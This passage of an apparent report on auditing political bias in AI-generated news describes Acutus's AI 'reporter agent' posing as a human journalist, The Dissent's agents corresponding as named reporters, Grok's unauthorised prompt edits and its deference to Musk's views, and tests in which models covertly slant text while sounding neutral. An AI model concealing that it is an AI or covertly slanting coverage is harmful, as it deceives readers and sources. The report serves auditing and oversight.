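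The same code explains Michael Chen. It refers to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and a dashboard message says that interviews the agent submits will appear there for review. Johnston found no trace of a journalist by that name at Acutus and concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor whom Acutus quoted, had described the site on LinkedIn as the work of independent journalists. Other quotations seemed to come from existing web pages, and some came from unnamed Republican strategists whose views suited the article.

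At least one Acutus story went beyond slanted coverage. After John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, made remarks about people burning down data centres, Acutus listed the clients of his video business and reported asking each whether they would keep working with the firm.

Acutus disclosed nothing about its process, but because it was careless, Johnston got something closer to full logs than many honest operators offer. Johnston reports the label on the background field but not what anyone typed into it, and those entries would have been the best evidence of who wanted which story.

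### Who was behind Acutus

Johnston's case about who is responsible rests on a chain of associations, some much stronger than others. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy, a cause that suited one of Novus's clients, a home builders' association. It also published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' lobby and a Novus client, wanted that law. The article's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements", although the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA.

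Johnston infers from this that Novus was operating the site. The overlap is too specific to be a coincidence, but it would fit about as well if somebody else ran Acutus and Novus was one of its customers. Johnston judged that more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, for interests ranging from cinemas to natural gas, and either arrangement would account for that mixture.

The link to OpenAI takes three more steps. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC launched with $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of Acutus's articles covered AI, and they made arguments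 similar to the super PAC's. Johnston's headline says that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, while the text says more cautiously that the group "may be using" the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which is right for the evidence available that week.

Leading the Future then supplied evidence itself. In a reply reproduced by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the super PAC said it had not known about the platform and did not use it. It added, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and said it had ended the vendor's engagement. So a contractor to the super PAC did use Acutus, which is enough to refute the site's claim to independence for at least some of its articles. The super PAC did not name the vendor or say who paid for which story,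 and outsiders cannot check its claim that it knew nothing. Obsolete also states that the super PAC's sister organisation, Build American AI, was paying the contractor, but the reply does not establish that.

OpenAI has denied involvement in the wider operation. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future and has no view of its operations. It does not mention Acutus, but it says that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. Brockman and his wife each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. OpenAI says they did so in a personal capacity.

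One text message may conflict with that account. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a message of May 3 in which Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, counted OpenAI among four entities funding the project. Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company has paid anything, and Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money. Even if he was right, the message is about who funds the lobbying group and does not show that OpenAI knew about a news site its contractor had used. As of early August, Acutus was still online but had published nothing since the exposé, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*.

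Johnston has a stake in this dispute, having previously been targeted by what the article describes as the same political network. Anyone with a browser could read the same data, so the technical findings do not depend on Johnston's impartiality, though the conclusions about money and motive depend on it more.

### How instructions set slant

The Dissent, which covers San Francisco, displays many of its instructions, whereas Acutus hid its own. Dakota Carrasco, who works at the investment firm BlackRock, built The Dissent and runs it alone, working on it 10 to 15 hours a week. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that The Dissent lists the models its agents use and the sites they read, and lets visitors follow how each story developed, run by run. Some of these records end with an agent concluding that nothing is worth a story, which gives an auditor rare evidence of what an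 outlet turns down.

Carrasco gave each agent a name, a beat and a personality. The City Hall reporter, Bex Connolly, is "skeptical without being snide". The sports reporter, Sal Moreno, promises "no bro-science, no Rogan-style credulity, no right-coded grift", a reference to the podcaster Joe Rogan. The last phrase names only one political side. If it is also in the agent's system prompt, it could make the agent more skeptical of a dubious supplement sold by a conservative podcaster than of one sold by a progressive wellness influencer. This hardly matters in a match report, but it could matter when an athlete endorses a candidate, and it would matter a great deal if the City Hall reporter had the same instruction.

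An instruction can bias coverage without naming a side. Reporters can reasonably be sceptical of City Hall, but in San Francisco, where every mayor since 1964 has been a Democrat, that scepticism falls mostly on one party. WIRED reports that one of the writing tones in RuntimeWire's software is called "contrarian". An agent set to that tone will tend to disagree with the prevailing view before it has read anything about the story, so the direction of its slant depends on what that view is.

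The Dissent's wording is public, so testing it would be easy. An auditor could give the sports agent the same 50 stories under three prompts: the original, one without "no right-coded grift", and one that changes "right-coded" to "left-coded". If the articles barely differ, the phrase has little effect. But a public biography may not match the system prompt, and only the prompt steers the agent.

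The site's disclosure has other limits. The outlet says every story carries its full provenance, but Mission Local found an article that closely followed a Mission Local investigation published 56 days earlier. The article credited the reporter but didn't link to the original. Disclosure on the website also doesn't reach everyone who deals with the outlet. When Robert Briseño, a spokesman for the city of Vallejo, emailed a correction to the reporter "Devon Park", Park thanked him and offered to talk on a call. Briseño learned that Park was an AI agent only when Carrasco wrote later.

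Grok, a chatbot rather than a news outlet, provides the clearest evidence that a prompt can change a system's politics within hours. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. An AI newsroom with that line in its research agent's prompt would have published accurate, calmly worded articles that omitted one kind of criticism.

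On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

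Publishing the prompt did not prevent the next failure. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Many people blamed a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it. But when xAI apologised on July 12, it traced the behaviour to a software update that had put old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and another described it as not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. If xAI's account is right, people studying the current prompt on GitHub were seeing only part of the instructions Grok received.

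That month users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own on a contested subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no view of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The behaviour came from the model's training and its knowledge of who had made it, so an auditor who read every instruction but never ran the system would have missed it.

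### When an audit expires

A swap test measures one configuration of model, prompts, tools, sources and settings, any of which can change the day after the audit. Carrasco told Mission Local about plans to diversify the agents' sources and train the editor agents to require more than one source per story. These changes would be improvements, but they would also make any earlier audit of The Dissent out of date. If an outlet changes its prompt every ten days, an annual audit covers a configuration that is in use for only about 3% of the year.

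The model can change without the operator doing anything, because a company that rents out a model may update or withdraw it. If the company offers a fixed version, the operator can ask for it, but can use it only until the company retires it. Switching to a better model may also change the politics of the coverage. The new model may follow the old prompt more literally, so that a vague instruction to "challenge official claims", which the old model mostly ignored, begins to shape every story about the government.

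A full audit after every edit would be impractical, but an operator can keep a fixed set of swap tests and rerun them whenever something changes. The operator could also compute a hash from the prompts, model version, source list and settings, and print it under each article. The auditor's report would include the hash of the version audited, so readers could see when an article's hash no longer matched. The hash only reflects changes the operator records, so it would miss an unannounced update by the company that supplies the model. For that reason, the tests also need to run on a schedule.

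### Remedies and their weaknesses

Publishing prompts is the easiest remedy, and a dated history of changes makes them much more useful, because an auditor can compare coverage before and after each edit. The published text may not be everything the system receives, however, as Grok's case shows. Publication also helps people manipulate the outlet. A lobbyist who knows that the assignment editor favours stories with a named official and a figure in the first line will write press releases to match.

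Tamper-evident logs deal with a different problem, which is an operator who tidies the record before the auditor arrives. The usual method is a chain of hashes. Each new hash covers the latest entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry in the log, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If the operator alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, every hash from the 500th onwards changes. The operator sends the latest hash to an outsider each evening, so any later change to that day's entries will produce a mismatch with the outsider's copy.

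The chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the operator made them, but it can't prove that they were true or complete at the time. A client could phone the operator with a story idea, and the log would show only that the operator entered a lead. An operator could also run a second, unlogged system and paste its articles into the first. Auditors can make this harder by requiring a complete log trail for every published article and rerunning some stories from their recorded inputs. A model's output varies between runs, so one mismatch means little, but if 50 reruns never produce anything like the published article, something is missing from the log.

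Unannounced sampling helps stop an outlet from behaving well only during an audit. If an outlet uses a slanted prompt on one day in ten, an auditor who examines ten random days has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one slanted day, and needs 22 days for a 90% chance. Short lapses are much easier to miss. An auditor checking one random day a month would have had a 1 in 31 chance of picking July 8, when Grok's old instructions were active. Sampling works better after the fact, from logs whose hashes the operator has already handed over, because the operator can't go back and prepare the chosen days. The auditor still has to recognise that a day's coverage is slanted, which may require reading many stories.

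Independent auditors can combine these methods, but if the operator pays them, it can choose a lenient firm, limit the scope to wording or keep a bad report private. The operator has less control if it signs an agreement beforehand that lets the auditor choose what to sample and publish the findings. Johnston needed no permission and owed Acutus nothing, but such an outsider depends on the operator's mistakes. If Acutus had kept its database private, the only evidence would have been a detector result, an odd email and a list of suspicious topics.

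Auditors should also ask for a signed list of owners, funders and clients, regardless of what the law requires outlets to disclose, and compare it with company registers, election filings and the client lists of public relations firms. An outlet could sign a false list, but it would then be lying rather than staying silent, and somebody could later expose the lie. Cost will limit all of these checks. Similarweb, a traffic-tracking firm, estimates that The Dissent had 5,787 visits in July 2026, and a professional audit could easily cost more than a year of running the site. For an outlet that small, one person working evenings could publish a history of prompt changes, a daily hash and a statement of who funds it.

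## What political-bias tests of language models can tell an auditor

Even when an outlet is too small to pay for an audit, other people have tested the language models it uses. Researchers have given the models political questionnaires, members of the public have rated their answers, and developers have published their own evaluations. An auditor who knows which model an outlet uses can look up the results for free. But nearly all of these results describe how a model answers questions, while an outlet uses it to choose, research and write stories.

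### Political questionnaires

The earliest studies mostly gave models quizzes written for people. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. The test converts their answers into a position on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

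In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT and its rivals usually scored left of centre on political-bias tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these findings, including those from David Rozado's tests of 24 models.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) doubted that the Political Compass test measured anything stable in language models. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had pressed the model to pick one of the test's four options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. Most of the invalid replies set out arguments for both sides. So a model that takes a side only when pressed may never take one in ordinary use.

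Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its opinion of the statements instead of how it perceived them, its position on the test moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions in 2020. They then asked for free text, such as a blog post, which is closer to a news article than quiz answers are. In free text, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 of the 62 statements after mostly agreeing with them in the quiz, and about two thirds of its changes on economic questions were towards the right.

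The direction of the lean has been more consistent than its size. GPT-3.5 stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly because Rozado found the same direction on several questionnaires. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran eight models through 300 set-ups that varied the language, instructions and answer format. These details changed the results considerably, but most models still came out libertarian-left on average. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, placed 25 of 26 models in the libertarian-left quarter.

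But it is hard to predict a model's news coverage from its position on the compass. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Chatterjee gave models political roles and found that the effect on later tasks depended on the task and the data, and did not simply follow from the role's compass quadrant.

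Most of this testing is also in English. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral points as the choice of model did. An auditor of Redazione Zero, which publishes in Italian, or Moj Kraj, which covers Croatia, should therefore give little weight to an English score, even one for the model the outlet uses.

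### What Democrats and Republicans perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked Americans to rate the slant of ordinary answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. The raters compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

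*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more informative, because partisans usually notice slant against their own side more readily than slant in its favour. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

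Perceived slant can still differ from actual slant, since an accurate answer will look biased to a reader who has the facts wrong. Hall accepts that on some matters of fact or principle, accuracy may have to outweigh perception. The researchers limited this problem by asking mostly about conflicts of values. On the death penalty, for example, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition because execution allows no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. An agent reporting on a death penalty bill would also have to choose whom to include, so similar omissions could easily appear in news.

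The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. People found these answers less slanted and of higher quality, and the effect on perceived slant was particularly strong among Republicans. Any operator could easily add such an instruction to a system prompt. But the neutral answers used more words like "balance", "complex" and "careful", and readers may have rated them better because they sounded cautious.

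Phan and colleagues later measured the downside of that caution. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the passage on even-handedness from the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot. With the passage, the score for treating counterpart subjects in similar language rose from 39% to 51%, while the score for giving direct, substantive help fell from 64% to 52%. An outlet may not mind losing some of that help, since it doesn't need a model that eagerly argues one side, but it should be concerned if the articles become vague.

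### Developers' own tests

Developers were already testing for political bias when President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that gave them another reason to. The order, signed on July 23, 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Hall objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. In December, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the memo, agencies may ask vendors for the results of their bias tests, such as tests that use prompt pairs on political topics, but they don't have to. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

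The order covers government purchases, so a news outlet can ignore it, but it has probably made test results easier to find. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November 2025 publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". However, Anthropic had been reporting political bias results for each new model since February, before the order.

OpenAI published its method first, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal or conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. An AI judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five kinds of bias:

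- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a legitimate dispute more than the other
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The older scores were already low, at worst 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to be objective did not score zero. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of bias, but that total includes non-political responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. That rate is more relevant to an outlet that covers parliament, because almost everything it writes is political.

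An auditor should ask for the five scores separately. Two of them concern how a model treats a user's opinions, and a writing agent usually has no such user. Uneven coverage matters most in news, and it was one of the three most common kinds of bias OpenAI found. An outlet's research agent spends much of its time finding and selecting sources, but the test left out web search because other systems handle those tasks.

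Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of opposing requests, such as arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy and arguing for the Republicans'. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checked whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

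Anthropic tested its own models, Grok and Llama with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so the comparison was not quite even. It also checked its judge, Claude, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked it down for not doing what the user had asked. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether the judge treats a noncommittal answer as fair.

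### Outside checks in 2026

Anthropic released its test for others to use, and Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, ran it on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%. The group's results for Anthropic's models were close to Anthropic's own. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, whereas Grok 4 had scored 96% in the original test. Changes to the model, different settings or the way the answers were graded could each explain part of the gap.

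Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test, in which a model must praise and criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge looks for uneven use of 38 techniques, including euphemism, loaded verbs and burying information mid-paragraph. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a critique of particular doctrines and movements. None of the seven leading models tested reached 50% on this measure, which the researchers call sentiment consistency, though some had scored 90% or more on Anthropic's test.

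These low scores are partly a result of which people were paired. The list pairs Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. A fair writer would describe the two people in each pair differently, because they have said and done different things. The scores are more useful for comparing models, which were all tested on the same pairs, than for estimating how biased any one model is.

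Used that way, the tests give OpenAI's claim some independent support. GPT-5 scored 43% for sentiment consistency, against 28% for GPT-4o and 35% for o3. The later GPT-5.1 fell to 32%. Grok varied even more, with Grok 4.1 Fast scoring best of the seven leading models and Grok 4.3 worst.

Timoneda, using a different method, also found a change between Grok releases. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, the user revealed a randomly chosen political identity in small talk before asking about a political topic. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. In the 2025 ratings, Americans perceived xAI's models as having the second-strongest lean to the left. An auditor who relied on those ratings for an outlet running on Grok 4.3 would probably look for slant in the wrong direction.

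All of these models have successors. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in 2026, perform about as well as its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. An auditor still has to find a test of the exact version the outlet uses, and for a recent release the developer's own test may be the only one.

### Where the lean comes from

It is still unclear why most models lean left, as Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) wrote after studying seven prominent models. The main possible causes are the text that models first learn from, later training on human ratings, and deliberate choices by developers.

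Amayuelas and colleagues found that the average of the other ten models predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. They also compared paired passages for and against a position and graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The tilt went in the same direction for all 11 models. Developers draw on much of the same public text, which would help explain the resemblance, but similar training after the first stage could also produce it.

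The case that human ratings are a source of political bias rests on comparing models before and after they are trained on those ratings. This training can pass on the raters' politics, and the guidelines they work from can also influence the model. Phan and colleagues cite research by Potter and others in which 18 models favoured Biden over Trump, and more strongly after training on instructions and ratings. They also cite Fulay and others, who found that training a model to be truthful moved it to the left. That might be because accurate statements suited the left more often on the questions tested, or because the training examples were themselves skewed.

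Developers make deliberate choices, and the published ones aim at neutrality. Anthropic rewards its models for matching written traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A small amount of training can change a model's political lean substantially. Rozado shifted models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum, and Phan and colleagues made a small model's policy choices noticeably more centrist with about 1,000 prompts. A developer could therefore give a model a lean on purpose, but finding a lean doesn't show that the developer intended it. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the training process, and outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour. Some apparent lean may also be a reaction to the name attached to a text rather than to its content.

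An auditor can use the evidence without settling what causes the tilt. If the tilt appears in every major model, changing supplier won't remove it, and the operator will have to correct it through instructions, checks or further training. If it appears in only one model, changing supplier is the easier remedy.

### From chat answers to news stories

A model could score 95% for even-handedness and still favour one party in the stories it picks. Paired requests can't detect this because the tester chooses the subjects.

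*Polistemics* (2026) tested models as sources of information on German and Dutch politics, varying the quality of the material they were given. When that material was complete, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. Larger gaps between parties appeared when it was vague, contradictory or missing, as it often is in the first hours of a breaking story. In the worst case, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 28 percentage points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. Most of the gaps came from how faithfully models used the material and how well they conveyed uncertainty. Very little came from taking sides, so an auditor looking for partisan language would have missed them.

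Tests of left-right bias on American issues also tell an auditor little about foreign coverage. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent conflicts involving different countries. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22% and 14% of the pairs, while no other model did so in more than 3%. An outlet using either Qwen model could question one government's account of a border clash and accept another's, whatever its score on healthcare and guns.

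Some outlets use a model to sort articles, another skill that chat tests don't measure. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. If an operator told such a model to keep equal numbers of left- and right-leaning stories, some neutral stories would count toward the left's share, and the mix would tilt right.

The operator is the largest source of difference between a developer's score and an outlet's behaviour. Anthropic says customers who build on its models may configure them to reflect their own values and perspectives, within its usage policy. To test how far models will slant their writing on instruction, Phan and colleagues told four of them to write about hundreds of political topics while secretly favouring the left, then again while secretly favouring the right. Both versions had to sound neutral and make no false claims. An AI judge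 decided whether the two versions clearly differed in framing. The table shows the results beside the same models' scores on the two tests of bias.

| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | Sentiment consistency | Topics with a clear covert slant when instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% | 12% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% | 99% |

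Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same scores in the first two columns, but Claude Opus 4.7 slanted its text on request nearly every time, while GPT-5.5 seldom did so clearly. A high score for even-handedness therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse an operator who wants a slant. GPT-5.5's low figure is also weak evidence that it would refuse, because it comes from one pair of prompts and an operator could try many others.

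An operator can also change a model's politics without meaning to. Timoneda cites work by Bućan and others in which a persona written into the system prompt, rather than the model, determined the answers to political questionnaires. The Dissent gives each of its agents a personality. The material an agent reads might have a similar effect. OpenAI found that emotionally charged prompts made its models less objective, and that charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Campaign press releases are often just as charged, but OpenAI tested users' questions, so an auditor would have to check whether an agent summarising a release reacts the same way.

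Published results may not apply to the model as an outlet runs it, even if the operator adds nothing. Anthropic measured its 2025 scores with its chatbot's system prompt in place. An outlet that connects its software directly to the model doesn't get that prompt unless the operator copies it in.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting conclusions to that setting. Anthropic's test is a convenient starting point because its prompts are public. An auditor could replace the essays and jokes with pairs of news tasks, such as 300-word reports on a bill, that differ only in the sponsor's party. The auditor would then run them on the outlet's exact model version, with and without the outlet's system prompt. If 90% of pairs are even-handed without the system prompt and 70% with it, the system prompt has caused the difference.

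## Testing which stories are chosen

An auditor can ask an agent for two reports on the same bill, changing only the sponsor's party. This doesn't test story selection, because the auditor has already decided that the bill is news. In normal operation the outlet makes that decision, and readers see only the stories it chose. Readers can check an unfair article against the record, and the politician it wrongs will usually complain. Omissions are harder to detect because there is no article to check, and the party that benefits has no reason to point them out.

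### The editor at the gate

Researchers call this kind of selection gatekeeping. The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the idea to describe how food reaches a family's table, and David Manning White, an American journalism professor, applied it to news in 1950. White persuaded the wire editor of a small Midwestern newspaper, whom he called "Mr. Gates", to save the stories that news agencies sent during one week in February 1949. The editor used about a tenth of them and wrote on each of the others why it had not run. Many of his reasons were practical, such as a lack of space, but others were personal: he disliked suicide stories and dismissed some items as propaganda.

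White concluded that news selection is highly subjective. In 1977 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reexamined White's figures and pointed out that the mix of subjects the editor printed was close to the mix the news agencies had sent. The editor had strong opinions about individual stories, but the agencies had largely determined that mix. An AI outlet's list of feeds may also determine its mix of subjects, so an auditor who studies only the agent that picks the stories could miss much of the selection.

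RuntimeWire published only 2.3% of its 71,796 stories over 11 weeks, which makes it far more selective than White's editor. Ingram's account suggests that its agents wrote all of those stories. That would mean about 930 stories a day on a daily budget of roughly $100, or 11 cents each, so the total may include incoming items that the system screened but never drafted. Either way, the outlet rejected about 43 candidates for every one it published.

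People also make some of these choices. Forward Future reports that about half of RuntimeWire's stories begin with something Merket spots, and that Merket made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten stories over a recent month. If half of the published articles began that way, those that began with the software's leads make up only about 1.1% of the 71,796. An auditor should calculate separate publication rates for Merket's leads and the software's, because a combined rate could hide a slant in either group.

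A small scoring bias distorts coverage more when an outlet publishes a smaller share of the stories it considers. Suppose an agent scores every candidate for newsworthiness, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the outlet runs everything above 70, which is about 2.3% of candidates. If the agent marks down stories that embarrass one party by two points, the outlet will run only 1.4% of them, about 40% fewer than it would without the bias. At an outlet that publishes a quarter of its candidates, as Moj Kraj roughly does, the same two points would remove about 24%.

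### How language models judge news

*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, Northwestern University, 2025) tested whether language models could find leads for a reporter who covers AI in newsrooms. The prompt defined newsworthiness by timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. Three of the researchers went through 20 trade articles, identified 75 examples of newsrooms using AI, and rated each from 1 to 5. Five OpenAI models then did the same task.

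The best model, o3, found 72 of the 75 examples, but the models were much less precise when they rated them. Depending on the model, the rating equalled the human average for 14% to 46% of the examples and came within one point of it for 72% to 92%. The human raters didn't agree much with each other either, scoring between 0.03 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor therefore can't treat one editor's ratings as the correct answers and count a model's departures from them as bias.

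The researchers next ran o3 on live news alerts for a week, and one of them, a reporter on the beat, checked 20 of the 274 items it extracted. The average ratings were close, 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but their ratings of individual items were within a point of each other only 47% of the time. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The sample is too small to show that o3 was guessing, but the close averages are little evidence that it would choose the same stories as the reporter.

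Where they disagreed, the model tended to overrate technically novel items with few details, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and underrate concrete projects that were already making a difference. In political news, the same bias might favour a bold new plan over an evaluation of an old one, which would help whichever party makes more announcements. This is a guess, since the beat tested had no political parties in it, and an auditor would have to test it on political stories.

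Operators can also influence this judgement through the prompt. Agent Community's *AgentBrief* describes an AI agent that curates news about other AI agents, and states, "The prompt is the editorial policy." In this system, ordinary software runs the fixed steps and the model decides only what matters, which the operator says makes the output easier to audit. An auditor can read such a prompt, but a word like "impact" still leaves the model to decide whom a story must affect and how much.

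A swap test can show how the model uses that freedom. An auditor could take a real batch of candidate stories sent to RuntimeWire's assignment editor, change the party in one story and run the agent many times with each version. The other candidates have to stay the same, because a story chosen on a slow news day may be passed over on a busy one. The auditor should also shuffle the list between runs, since a model may favour whatever comes first.

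### Building the candidate pool

The swap test checks the selecting agent but not the feeds, filters and rules around it. To test the whole outlet, an auditor needs a candidate pool of all the stories the outlet could have run in a given period. Every way of deciding which stories belong in the pool brings in its own standard.

The simplest pool is the outlet's own intake, if the operator shares the production logs. This pool shows which stories the agents rejected, but it omits stories that the chosen feeds never carried. If an outlet reads ten sites that ignore one party's scandals, it can publish every scandal it receives and still have a slanted front page.

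News agency feeds are broader, and an outsider can subscribe to them. Using them means accepting the agencies' idea of news, which tends to favour national politics and events with a clear date. They would be a poor standard for an outlet like Moj Kraj, since agencies rarely report on village councils.

Court and parliamentary records don't depend on journalists' judgement, and they include cases that the press ignored. They also contain thousands of routine items that no outlet would run, so the auditor has to decide which ones matter. The governing party usually controls much of parliament's timetable, and prosecutors decide which politicians reach court. A scandal that ends in a quiet resignation may leave no official record.

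The remaining option is to compare the outlet's choices with what other outlets published. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool of the same name, developed mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, that tracks ten large publishers, from the Guardian to Breitbart. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorts each article by subject, tone and political lean, and people check its work. One view shows what share of its articles each publisher gives to a subject, and users can narrow the subject, for instance from politics to the 2024 election to the presidential horse race. Shares allow a fairer comparison than counts, because a small outlet will publish less about everything. Another view groups similar articles from the same day into events and marks which publishers covered each one.

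An auditor could add an AI outlet to that grid as an eleventh publisher. A single gap would mean little for an outlet that runs 20 stories a day, but repeated gaps that all spare the same party would need explaining. Wang and colleagues accept that there is usually no true value to compare a publisher with, so they look for differences between publishers or changes over time. The method can't find a story that all ten publishers ignored. It would also make an outlet look odd for covering neglected subjects, even though that coverage might be the best reason to read it.

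Omissions are also harder to interpret in smaller markets. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) grouped 8,358 Albanian articles from 124 sources into 3,551 events, of which only 1,340 appeared in more than one source. The other 62% each appeared in a single source, so missing one of them is normal and isn't evidence of slant. Some of these single-source events may also be artefacts of the method, which groups articles partly by shared words. If one outlet writes about a "reform" and another about "cuts", the software could treat one event as two and record an omission by each outlet.

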